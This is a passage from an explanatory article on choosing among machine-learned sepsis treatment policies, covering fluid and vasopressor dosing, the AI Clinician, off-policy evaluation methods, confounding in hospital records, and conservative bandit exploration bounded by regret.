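# Conservative exploration with confidence bounds for choosing among AI-learned sepsis treatment policies

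## Sepsis treatment and the problem of learning from patients

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that sepsis accounted for an estimated 21.4 million deaths in 2021, almost a third of all deaths worldwide. About four in ten patients with septic shock, the most severe form, die.

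In sepsis, doctors support the circulation mainly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. Since at least 2017, researchers have searched hospital records for better dosing rules using reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the outcomes of earlier actions. The best-known result is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2018. Several such rules now exist, but none is known to be better than ordinary care, and finding out would mean using them on patients. Conservative exploration methods try uncertain options while keeping the loss relative to a trusted baseline under a stated limit. They rely on confidence bounds, the highest and lowest values of an outcome that the data so far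 make plausible.

### Fluids, vasopressors and the balance between them

Clinicians diagnose septic shock when a patient needs vasopressors to hold a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg despite adequate fluids, and blood lactate, a marker of strained metabolism, exceeds 2 mmol/L. According to *Fluids in sepsis* (McMullan and Silversides, 2026), inflammation has by then relaxed the vessel walls, so blood pools in widened veins and less of it returns to the heart. Small vessels leak, and the heart muscle may also weaken.

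Fluid refills the veins and can raise the heart's output. Output rises in only about half of patients, and in those with shock the gain often fades within an hour. Much of the fluid then leaks into the tissues, where it squeezes the capillaries and lengthens the distance oxygen must travel. Congested veins also hinder the kidneys, so urine output falls, which can prompt a doctor to give even more fluid.

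Two trials show how serious the harm can be. In the FEAST trial, which enrolled over 3,000 severely ill children with fever, about 10.5% of those who received a rapid dose of fluid died within 48 hours, compared with 7.3% of those who did not. Andrews and colleagues tested an aggressive protocol in adults with septic shock. Patients on the protocol received a median of 3.5 litres of fluid in six hours, compared with 2 litres under usual care, and more of them died (48.1% compared with 33%). The protocol also included vasopressors and transfusions, so fluid may not explain the whole difference.

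Vasopressors also carry risks when patients receive too little or too much. Norepinephrine, the usual first choice, tightens arteries and veins and modestly strengthens the heartbeat. Too little leaves blood pressure low, and prolonged low pressure is associated with higher mortality. Too much can disturb the heart's rhythm and cut off blood to the limbs, sometimes so severely that they must be amputated. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime, 2026) reports a study of 250 patients in which 34% developed rhythm disturbances, and the risk rose with both the peak dose and the length of the infusion. It also cites a survival rate of only 17% among patients on very high doses. However, the sickest patients receive the highest doses, so that figure mixes the effect of the drug with the severity of the illness. Hospital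 records mix the two in the same way, and a computer that learns from them has to account for this.

The dispute is largely about the order and proportion of fluids and vasopressors. Early norepinephrine may shorten the period of low blood pressure and reduce the amount of fluid given. But constricting the blood vessels of a patient with too little circulating volume may raise the measured pressure while worsening blood flow through the tissues. Large trials have not settled the matter. In CLASSIC, with 1,554 patients, the restrictive group received a median of 1.8 litres of fluid and had a 90-day mortality of 42.3%, compared with 3.8 litres and 42.1% in the standard group. CLOVERS randomised 1,563 patients and found 14.0% mortality with restricted fluids and 14.9% with liberal fluids. In the ARISE FLUIDS trial, restricted fluids with early vasopressors also did not increase days alive and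 out of hospital, according to the abstract on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal.

Patients in both arms of CLASSIC had already received about 3 litres of fluid before they joined, which may have hidden a difference between the arms. McMullan and Silversides think it likely that some groups of patients do better with more fluid and others with less, and a trial average would hide both effects. If they are right, a rule that fits the dose to the patient could work better than any fixed strategy, which is the medical case for learning such a rule.

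### Standard care in 2026

Any new rule has to compete with standard care, for which the main reference is the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guideline (2026). Its panel suggests giving at least 30 mL of crystalloid (a salt solution) per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. If blood pressure stays low after the initial fluid, doctors give vasopressors, although in unstable shock they may start fluid and vasopressors together. The panel recommends an initial pressure target of 65 mmHg, with a range of 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 or older. Doctors start with norepinephrine and add vasopressin if the norepinephrine dose keeps rising.

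Most of this advice rests on weak evidence. The panel rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate for the pressure target of 65, low for the 30 mL/kg of fluid, and very low for giving fluids before vasopressors. The fixed volume is especially contentious. McMullan and Silversides trace it to the average amount patients had received before entering clinical trials, and no robust trial has compared it directly with smaller or larger volumes. In *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice*, panel members Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond (2026) acknowledge that a fixed volume may ignore differences between patients and contribute to fluid overload.

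For patients whose organs still lack blood flow after the first 30 mL/kg of fluid, the panel suggests either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, so two hospitals can follow the guideline and treat the same patient differently. Conservative exploration measures every loss against a baseline policy, but standard care is a range of practices. A computer can only estimate it from what clinicians in a particular set of records tended to do.

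### One patient as a series of decisions

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman weighing 70 kg enters intensive care with pneumonia. Her mean arterial pressure is 54 mmHg and her lactate is 4.1 mmol/L. These measurements, along with her age, heart rate, kidney tests and other entries in her record, make up her *state*. The AI Clinician and *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) both use 48 such features.

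An *action* is the treatment for the next four hours, a fluid dose paired with a vasopressor dose. Researchers usually sort each drug into five levels, which gives 25 possible actions. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use boundaries that work out as follows for a four-hour step:

| Level | Total fluid in four hours | Highest vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) |
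|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 mL | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 mL | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 mL | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 mL or more | 0.45 or more |

At the first decision, the team gives her 2,100 mL of fluid (30 mL/kg) and starts norepinephrine, which reaches 0.10. These doses are fluid level 4 and vasopressor level 2.

Four hours later her pressure is 61 and her lactate 3.2, but she needs more oxygen. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Two reasonable policies differ here: one would give another 1,000 mL of fluid and keep the norepinephrine unchanged, while the other would give 250 mL and raise the norepinephrine to 0.25. The guideline allows both, and the team follows the second. By the third decision, at hour eight, her pressure is 67 and her lactate 2.3, so the team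 gives no more fluid and lowers the norepinephrine to 0.15.

A real stay usually has more decisions than this; Sun and Tang follow patients for up to 80 hours, or 20 steps. Suppose hers ends here and she survives. Her course from the first decision to the outcome is one *episode*. Sun and Tang assign a reward of 100 for survival and 0 otherwise, so her episode earns 100. The *value* of a policy is the average reward it would earn over many such episodes. If 78 of every 100 patients like her would survive under a policy, its value is 78. Because the only reward comes at the end, a learner has to infer from many patients which of the three decisions helped her.

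The usual mathematical frame for all this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, define the episodic kind by its states, its actions, the number of steps $H$, a reward $r_h(s,a)$ at each step, a starting state, and the probability of moving to each next state after action $a$ in state $s$. The value of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ at step $h$ is then

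$$V_h^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_h+r_{h+1}+\dots+r_H \mid \text{state } s \text{ at step } h,\ \text{actions from } \pi\,\right],$$

the expected sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the episode. For the woman with pneumonia, $V_1^{\pi}$ is her outlook on admission and $V_2^{\pi}$ her outlook at hour four, if the team follows $\pi$ from then on.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real patients fit this assumption poorly. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that the AI Clinician ignores earlier states and so could recommend abrupt changes in vasopressor dose. The record also omits things a doctor can see. Devices don't log some of the fluid a patient loses, and a program might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with it.

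The four-hour step is another simplification. It treats a litre given in ten minutes and a litre spread over four hours as the same action, although the benefit of a rapid dose may be gone within one hour. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on old records. In one of their two training set-ups, policies with one-hour and two-hour steps had the best and most stable estimated results. Some studies still use four-hour steps, including *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026). That paper also sets the boundaries between dose levels from its own training data. "Level 3" can therefore mean different doses in different studies, so the doses must be put on one scale before the policies are compared.

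### Why an exploratory dose is different

A learner that always uses the policy with the best record so far is *exploiting* what it has learned. If it tries another policy to find out whether that one is better, it is *exploring*. Too little exploration can leave it with a mediocre policy permanently, because it never collects the data that would reveal a better one. But Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that exploratory actions can cause patients avoidable harm, which may even make exploration unethical.

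If the team had given the woman the extra litre at hour four as an experiment, they could not simply have taken it back out. The guideline panel suggests active fluid removal only after the acute phase, based on very low-certainty evidence, and McMullan and Silversides consider it unclear whether removal improves outcomes. A nurse can turn down a norepinephrine infusion, but if the drug has killed tissue in a finger, that tissue does not recover. The team also could not have rerun those four hours with the smaller dose. They would have seen only one outcome, and would have needed a comparison across many patients to learn what the litre did. The woman would have borne the risk, while most of the benefit would have gone to people who fall ill later.

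Sun and Tang call exploring new treatments infeasible in health care, and they restrict their policies to actions that clinicians have already taken in similar states. This is cautious, but if a better policy exists, every patient treated under the old one loses something, and existing records offer little to learn from about doses that clinicians seldom choose. Medicine also already explores through randomized trials. Andrews and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned patients to a protocol that turned out to have the higher mortality. Conservative methods add an explicit limit on the expected loss during learning.

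### Choosing once per patient or at every step

A *bandit* is a learning problem in which the learner picks one option, called an arm, in each round and sees only that option's outcome. For sepsis, each arm can be a candidate treatment policy and each round a patient. The learner picks a policy when a patient arrives, the team follows it for the entire stay, and the learner then records whether the patient survived. The doses still change every four hours, because the policy responds to the patient's state.

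In reinforcement learning, the learner can make a new choice at every step. It could explore during a patient's first four hours, return to standard care when her oxygen needs rise, and explore again later. It could also learn that one policy is better early in a stay and another is better later. A bandit that chooses among whole policies cannot learn this unless someone adds the combination as another arm.

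That freedom means the learner has more to estimate. A bandit choosing among four candidate policies must estimate four survival rates, while a step-by-step learner with 200 states and 25 actions faces 5,000 state-action pairs, many of which few patients will ever reach. Researchers score both kinds of learner by regret, the total outcome lost compared with always using the best policy.

### Three meanings of "safe"

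Papers on safe exploration define "safe" in quite different ways. The oldest definition in this line of work concerns the total reward over all patients. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Conservative Bandits*, using the example of a company that wants to test new strategies while keeping its revenue above a baseline at all times. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020), which mentions health care as a possible use, requires the learner's accumulated reward at every point to be at least $1-\alpha$ of what the default option would have earned. If 80% of patients survive under standard care and $\alpha$ is 0.05, then at least 152 of the learner's first 200 patients must survive, compared with the 160 expected under standard care.

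Even under standard care, the number of survivors among 200 such patients would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6, nearly as large as the permitted shortfall of 8. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that no algorithm can guarantee that its rewards will never fall below those the baseline actually obtains. Many guarantees therefore concern expected outcomes and hold with high probability rather than certainty.

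A limit on the total loss can still allow a large risk to a few people. A learner might give 190 patients standard care and the other ten a policy with 50% survival. The expected loss would be three lives, well within the limit of eight, but each of those ten patients would be 30 percentage points less likely to survive than under standard care. Xu and colleagues observe that existing conservative algorithms concentrate exploration in this way, one episode at a time.

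Safety can also mean protecting each patient's expected outcome. Li and colleagues require that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy in every episode has a value no lower than a threshold set somewhat below the baseline's value. This requirement would rule out the example of the ten patients above. Whether the total also stays near standard care depends on how far below the baseline the threshold is. A limit of four percentage points per patient keeps the expected loss over 200 patients to at most eight lives, but a limit of ten points would allow twenty.

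The third meaning is that certain acts never occur, regardless of the averages. The University of York blog post *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), by Paul Festor and Matthieu Komorowski of Imperial College London, describes a safety review that found the AI Clinician had no hard rules against obviously dangerous decisions. The team's clinicians then listed acts they considered dangerous beyond question. These were mainly extreme overdoses and underdoses of fluids or vasopressors, such as giving more fluid to a patient who is already overloaded or leaving very low blood pressure untreated. The team added extra penalties in training, which discourage such acts but do not rule them out.

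Limits on expected outcomes, whether for each patient or in total, do not rule out treatment that no doctor would accept. Suppose a policy orders two litres of fluid for patients whose lungs are already full of it, and a new patient has a 1% chance of reaching that state. The error can lower her chance of survival, as judged on admission, by at most one percentage point, so the policy could still satisfy both limits. Restricting a learner to permitted doses does not guarantee good outcomes either. It could pick the worst permitted dose every time, and its patients would then fare worse than under standard care, both individually and in total.

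## How candidate policies are trained and screened on hospital records

A program cannot safely learn to treat sepsis by trial and error, so researchers use offline reinforcement learning to train candidate policies on the records of patients whom doctors have already treated. These records show outcomes only for the doses the patients received, which makes it hard to train a good policy and even harder to evaluate one from the same kind of records.

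### Building the AI Clinician

Komorowski's team trained the AI Clinician on MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston teaching hospital that covers 2001 to 2012. It contained 17,083 admissions with sepsis that they could use. For the final test they set aside a second American database, eRI, with 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's data into four-hour steps. For each step they averaged measurements such as heart rate, added up the fluid given and recorded the highest vasopressor dose.

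The k-means algorithm then sorted the steps into 750 clusters with similar measurements. Each cluster became a state, and death and discharge were two more. Fewer clusters would have put patients who need different treatment in the same state, while more than 1,000 would have left many states with very few patients. The actions were the usual 25 dose combinations. For each drug, the team set the boundaries between the four non-zero dose levels so that each level held a quarter of the non-zero doses.

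Next the team used counts from the records to estimate how likely each action was to move a patient from one state to another. If doctors took an action 40 times in one state, and ten of those patients were in state 305 four hours later, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.25. The 13,666 training admissions, at about 14 steps each, supply an average of only about ten observations for each of the 18,750 pairs of state and action. Doctors avoid many of these pairs, so some have no observations. The team therefore discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which confined the program to doses that doctors gave fairly often.

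A patient who survived earned 100 and one who died earned −100. From these rewards and the counted probabilities, a procedure called policy iteration finds the policy with the highest value. It starts from a random policy $\pi$ and computes the value of every state $s$ under it:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

Here $T$ is the estimated probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$, and $R$ is the reward on arrival. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The team set it at 0.99, so a late death counted almost as much as an early one. The program then assigns each state the action with the highest expected value, recomputes the values, and repeats until no change of action improves them.

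The resulting policy is the best one for the estimated model, but it may not be the best for patients. Suppose 80% of patients in some state survive whatever dose they get. If only five of them received a particular dose, there is about a one-in-three chance that all five survived, and a procedure that selects the dose with the highest estimated value will tend to pick that one.

The clusters also depend on which patients are in the training sample, so the team built 500 models, each from a different random 80% of the MIMIC-III data. They estimated the value of each policy on the remaining 20%, resampled those patients to measure how much the estimate varied, and kept the model with the highest 95% lower confidence bound. This rule avoids policies with high but uncertain estimates, but it gives less protection against choosing a policy whose bound is high by chance. If each bound has a 5%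 chance of exceeding its policy's true value, about 25 of the 500 will do so. The highest bound may well be one of them, so the second database was a fairer test of the chosen policy.

There the median estimate was 56.9 for the clinicians' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician, on a scale from −100 to 100. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average and would have given patients vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Without discounting, a value of 84.5 corresponds to about 92% survival, whereas 83.6% of the patients in that database left hospital alive. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that the policy would have prevented around half of all deaths by changing the doses of two treatments. Given the nearly equal death rates in CLASSIC, an effect this large would be surprising, and the estimate depends heavily on the method used to calculate it.

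### Weighted importance sampling

That method was weighted importance sampling (WIS), a form of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating the value of a policy from patients treated under another one. A patient counts for more if the candidate policy would probably have given her the doses she received, and for less if it would probably have given her others. The formula that Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out amounts to

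$$\hat v_{\text{WIS}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_j \rho_j\,G_j}{\sum_j \rho_j},\qquad \rho_j=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $G_j$ is the outcome of patient $j$, $\rho_j$ is her weight, and $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy, an estimate of how often doctors chose each action in each state. Three invented patients with two decisions each show how it works. The fractions give the candidate's probability of the dose the patient received, divided by the doctors' probability of the same dose. Survival scores 100 and death 0.

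| Patient | First decision | Second decision | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 | 2.4 | 100 |
| B | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.4 | 100 |
| C | 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 |

The estimated value is (240 + 40 + 0) / 4.0 = 70, a little above the plain average of 67. Unequal weights make the sample less informative than an equally weighted sample of the same size. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 16 / 7.36, or about 2.2 patients, compared with the actual three.

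The candidate could instead be a fixed rule that recommends exactly one action in each state, as the AI Clinician does. If the rule agrees with the doctors at both of A's decisions but disagrees at B's first and at C's second, B and C have weights of zero. To keep such patients in the calculation, Komorowski's team softened their policy by treating it as choosing its recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. With that adjustment, A's weight is 4.9, B's is 0.002 and C's is 0.003. The estimate rises to 99.9 and the effective sample size falls to 1.0. The rule looks nearly perfect because A survived, and it would have scored close to zero if A had died.

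The share of patients treated as a candidate recommends throughout their stay shrinks with each decision. If a candidate and the doctors agreed on 80% of decisions, independently at each step, they would agree throughout a 14-step stay for only 4.4% of patients, or about 150 of the 3,417 admissions in the AI Clinician's validation set. At 50% agreement, the expected number is below one. Agreement can be much lower than 50% in practice. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reports that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states where they chose it 5% of the time or less.

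So the estimate is least reliable for the policies that differ most from ordinary care, which are the ones that might bring a real improvement. *EHR-MPC* (2026) reports the same weakness and adds a second check, a patient simulator trained on hospital records. Running a policy in the simulator requires no weights, but the result depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces the drugs' effects. The paper treats agreement between the two methods as stronger evidence than either alone. This is reasonable for random error, but two methods that learn from the same records can share a bias.

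### Fitted Q evaluation and the ranking of candidates

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids multiplying ratios. It estimates a quantity $Q(s,a)$, the expected outcome if a patient in state $s$ receives action $a$ and the team follows the candidate policy from then on. The program begins with a rough guess of $Q$. For every recorded step, it then computes a target,

$$r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a'),$$

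which is the reward at that step plus the candidate's expected outlook in the state the patient reached. It fits a statistical model to all the targets, uses the result as the new $Q$, and repeats. The value of the policy is the average outlook over the patients' first states.

The woman with pneumonia from the previous section was in a better state at hour eight, after 250 mL of fluid and more norepinephrine. If the candidate policy would choose an action with an estimated survival of 90% in that state with probability 0.7, and one with 80% with probability 0.3, the target for her second decision is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87. Her record contributes to the estimate even if the candidate would have treated her differently on admission, whereas WIS would have given it almost no weight. The drawback is that the fitted model has to extrapolate the value of doses that few patients received, and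 each round of fitting carries its errors back to earlier steps.

Tang and Wiens used a simulator to test which estimator ranks policies better, because the comparison requires knowing the policies' true values. The simulator had 1,440 patient states and eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. They generated 10,000 simulated patients for training and 10,000 for validation, trained 96 candidate policies, and repeated the experiment ten times. The rank correlation between estimated and true values, where 1 means a perfect ordering, was 0.89 for FQE and 0.74 for WIS. Running the policies in a learned model of the simulator gave 0.66. A doubly robust estimator, which uses importance weights to correct the errors of FQE, had the lowest correlation of the four estimators at 0.64, although in theory it should combine the strengths of FQE and WIS. The values that the training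 algorithm assigned to its own policies were of little use for ranking them, with a correlation below 0.3.

FQE is slow because it needs a new model for every candidate. Tang and Wiens found that a faster procedure worked about as well. They ranked all 96 policies with WIS, kept the best 24, and chose among those with FQE. With only 500 validation patients, this procedure no longer matched FQE alone. They also found that the five policies with the highest estimates nearly always included one close to the best, whichever estimator they used. Old records may therefore be more useful for producing a shortlist for a bandit to choose from than for picking a single policy.

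These results come from a simulator under favourable conditions. The simulated doctors chose treatments at random, so the data included many examples of every treatment in every kind of patient, and it had no missing values or measurement errors. When Tang and Wiens made the simulated doctors choose treatments more sensibly, the selected policies were generally slightly worse.

Results on real records are less consistent. *Position* (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset and found that the algorithms' apparent performance changed considerably with the metric and with the definition of states, actions and rewards. Policies that chose at random sometimes scored higher than trained ones. An earlier analysis, *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare*, found that the learned sepsis policy itself could change with the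 input features, the time step, the reward, and even the random seed, an arbitrary number used to start the training.

### Bootstrap bounds and hidden confounding

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, attached confidence bounds to individual doses. They used 21,189 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, with 335,703 transitions from one four-hour step to the next. Their model had 200 states and 30 actions. They used the bootstrap, in which they randomly sampled patients with replacement 100 times and retrained the model on each sample. This gave them 100 estimates of the value of each dose in each state. They rejected any dose whose estimates were significantly lower than those of the recommended dose.

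For one state, the program recommended no vasopressor and 500 to 960 mL of fluid. It accepts any dose with a statistically similar value, so a doctor sees a range of options, and it marks doses that never occur in the records. By this test, 69.9% of the doses clinicians had given were suboptimal at 99% confidence. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for short-term improvement in the predicted risk of death, the figure was 64.0%.

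Liu and colleagues applied a rank-sum test to the 100 bootstrap estimates as if each were a separate observation, so the result doesn't give 99% confidence that doctors were wrong in seven decisions out of ten. With 1,000 estimates, the same test would reject more doses even with no additional patients. A bound on the difference between two doses would have to come from the spread of the bootstrap estimates, which doesn't shrink when one computes more of them.

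Even a correctly computed bound covers only sampling error, the luck of which patients happened to be in the data. Confounding is a different problem. It arises when something that affects a patient's chances also affects which treatment she gets, and the record doesn't show it. Suppose a state contains 500 sicker and 500 less sick patients whom the recorded measurements cannot tell apart, and a vasopressor raises survival by five percentage points in both groups:

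| Group | Survival without drug | Survival with drug | Share who get the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 60% | 65% | 80% |
| Less sick | 90% | 95% | 20% |

Of the 500 patients who get the drug, 355 survive, or 71%. Of the 500 who don't, 420 survive, or 84%. The drug appears to lower survival by 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 18. With a hundred times as many patients, the interval would narrow to between 12.5 and 13.5, but the estimated effect would still have the wrong sign. Resampling can't correct this, because in every new sample the patients who get the drug still tend to be sicker than those who don't.

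Liu and colleagues found this bias in their own policies. When patients of different severity share a state, the program recommends less treatment than the sicker ones need. They reduced the problem by grouping patients according to the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome, but some mixing remained. In their estimates, the clinicians' policy also did not differ significantly from one that gave no vasopressors and at most 100 mL of fluid every four hours. Few intensive care doctors would believe that result, and it suggests the bias was still substantial.

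The decision to stop treating a dying patient is a different kind of confounder. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often withdraw vasopressors when they move a patient to comfort care, and that the records don't label this decision. A program that imitates doctors can therefore learn to withdraw vasopressors from patients who are getting worse. The abstract in AMIA's *Code Red on the Range* (2026), a conference session on sepsis, adds that FQE cannot detect this copied pattern.

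Komorowski's team had anticipated the problem in 2018 and excluded patients who had received vasopressors, stopped receiving them by the end of the data, and died within 24 hours. But that rule selects patients by their outcome, removing those who died soon after the drug stopped and keeping those who lived, which can make stopping look safer than it was. It would also remove a patient whose doctors stopped the drug too early.

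Missing treatment records can also shift the estimates. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compares simple fluid policies on MIMIC-III, using a total based on SOFA, an organ failure score where lower is better. A standard estimator gave 66.3 for always giving fluid and 67.2 for never giving it, with overlapping confidence intervals. An estimator that allows for unrecorded treatments gave 62.1 and 68.6, and the intervals no longer overlapped. The new figure for always giving fluid lies outside the standard estimator's 95% interval of 63.8 to 68.8. The second estimator makes its own assumptions and may not be right, but the standard interval left out an important source of uncertainty.

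### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician in 2019, and its developers, Komorowski and colleagues, answered it point by point. The most damaging observation, as the reply restates it, was that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the clinicians' policy. The developers answered that when WIS evaluates such a policy, it discards every patient who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest patients, who do well without treatment. They denied that the same effect explained the AI Clinician's score, because a policy biased in this way would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

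Their explanation of the zero-drug score is convincing, but it also means that the estimator they used to select the AI Clinician can rank withholding all treatment above intensive care. Their defence of the AI Clinician is weaker, because a policy can recommend vasopressors and still get a high score from the least ill of the patients whose doses happened to match its recommendations.

The critics had also tried to reproduce the work with 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model trained on a small part of the data. The attempt also left out patients for whom the hard decision was whether to start a drug. The objection is fair, and the attempt shows little about whether the original results are reproducible. The critics also compared their program's doses with those given to one patient, whose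 mean arterial pressure stayed near 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little change in vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues replied that one unusual patient proves nothing about a different model.

To support their model, the developers simulated 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This is a good fit, but it tests the model only on the treatment that doctors actually gave. A confounded model can reproduce those outcomes perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen under different treatment, which is the disputed question.

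As further evidence, the 2018 paper reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI Clinician's recommendations. Confounding could also produce this pattern, if doctors depart from their usual doses mainly for patients who are doing badly. The reply concedes a further flaw in the comparison, which averaged the difference in dose over the whole stay. A patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less therefore counted as a perfect match.

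The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests about the most practical concern, that the program would give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues defended early low doses as a reasonable strategy but accepted that the model might have learned some wrong decisions. They described it as a proof of concept, far from ready to direct treatment, and called for prospective tests. Bedside studies of later versions are a different kind of evidence.

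### Time steps and misaligned records

Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledged that four hours was a coarse time step. Sun and Tang compared step lengths, keeping the training procedure the same and converting doses from one length to another. They found an advantage for shorter steps in the set-up that used a static estimate of doctors' behaviour. A shorter step also means more decisions per stay, so weighted importance sampling has to multiply more ratios.

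Doctors act at irregular times, and converting their decisions to fixed time steps of any length changes the problem the program learns to solve. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found that policies trained on such converted data perform poorly when timing is irregular, and that retrospective evaluation on similarly converted data does not reveal this. The preprint *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the experiments, which used a simple navigation task and a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetes. The size of the effect in sepsis is unknown.

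*Off by a beat*, a June 2026 paper from Shengpu Tang's group, reported a more basic flaw in how sepsis data are prepared. The flaw, called temporal misalignment, is that patient states are paired with the wrong treatments in time. Suppose a nurse starts norepinephrine at one o'clock and the patient's blood pressure has risen by two o'clock. If a program pairs her average pressure from midnight to four with the dose over the same period, the recorded state already includes the drug's effect. The program then learns that doctors give norepinephrine to patients with fairly good pressure, when the pressure is good because of the norepinephrine. At the bedside, it would have to recommend a dose before that later pressure could be measured.

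OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper, reports that over 80% of existing studies have this flaw and that inappropriate recommendations occur in nearly half of patient states. The proposed remedy is to shift the data so that each state comes before the action paired with it. Validation records are usually prepared the same way as the training records, so confidence bounds don't reveal the error.

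### Policies built on language models

By late 2026 researchers were also building sepsis policies on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. A language model can read a patient's measurements as labelled text and propose treatment in clinical terms. But its recommendation is ordinarily free text, and off-policy evaluation needs the probability of every possible action. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* presents a system, R-LLMC, that restricts the model's answer to five vasopressor levels and five fluid levels so that it can compute an exact probability for each of the 25 combinations.

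The language model is trained only to imitate doctors, without using patient outcomes. At each decision, R-LLMC draws several proposals from it. A separate numerical model, trained on outcomes, ranks the proposals by estimated long-term value and favors those on which its two internal estimates agree. Another language model writes an explanation after the dose is chosen, so the explanation can't influence the choice.

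The number of proposals limits how far the system can depart from the doctors it imitates. If it draws four, its chance of selecting a given action is at most four times the language model's chance of proposing that action in one draw. This keeps the ratio at each step moderate if the language model imitates doctors well. However, the ratios multiply over a stay, and the proposals can still include a rarely recorded dose.

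On held-out MIMIC-III patients, the doubly robust estimate for R-LLMC was 0.214 higher than the estimate for clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). FQE also gave R-LLMC the higher estimate. R-LLMC's state comes from the record up to the moment of decision and its action covers the next four hours, which should avoid the misalignment that Tang's group described. But the comparison assumes that the 20 recorded variables capture everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival. The data are also the same Boston admissions from 2001 to 2012 that trained the AI Clinician, so the clinicians in the comparison were practising well before the 2026 guideline. When the developers reused the language model at a second site, they refitted the numerical parts to local data and evaluated only the choice of vasopressor level, so the fluid half of the policy has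 not been tested outside Boston.

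## Choosing among candidate policies with confidence bounds

To find the best policy on a shortlist drawn from old records, a hospital has to treat patients with the candidates. The simplest way is a bandit over whole policies, with standard care as one of the arms. *A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach for Online Expert Selection in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) tested this idea in simulation, with "experts" that each followed a fixed policy. Losses grew only logarithmically with the number of rounds and were smaller when each expert stayed in control for longer, probably because a longer round gives a better estimate of the expert's performance. In sepsis, however, a round is one patient and yields a single noisy outcome.

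### Regret

Let $\mu_i$ be the probability of survival under policy $i$, $\mu^*$ the highest of these probabilities, and $\Delta_i=\mu^*-\mu_i$ the gap between policy $i$ and the best one. If $I_t$ is the policy that patient $t$ receives, the regret after $n$ patients is

$$R_n=n\mu^*-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mu_{I_t}\right]=\sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[N_i(n)]$$

where $N_i(n)$ is the number of patients who received policy $i$. The second form, which *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013) also uses, reduces the problem to counting how often the learner tries each inferior policy.

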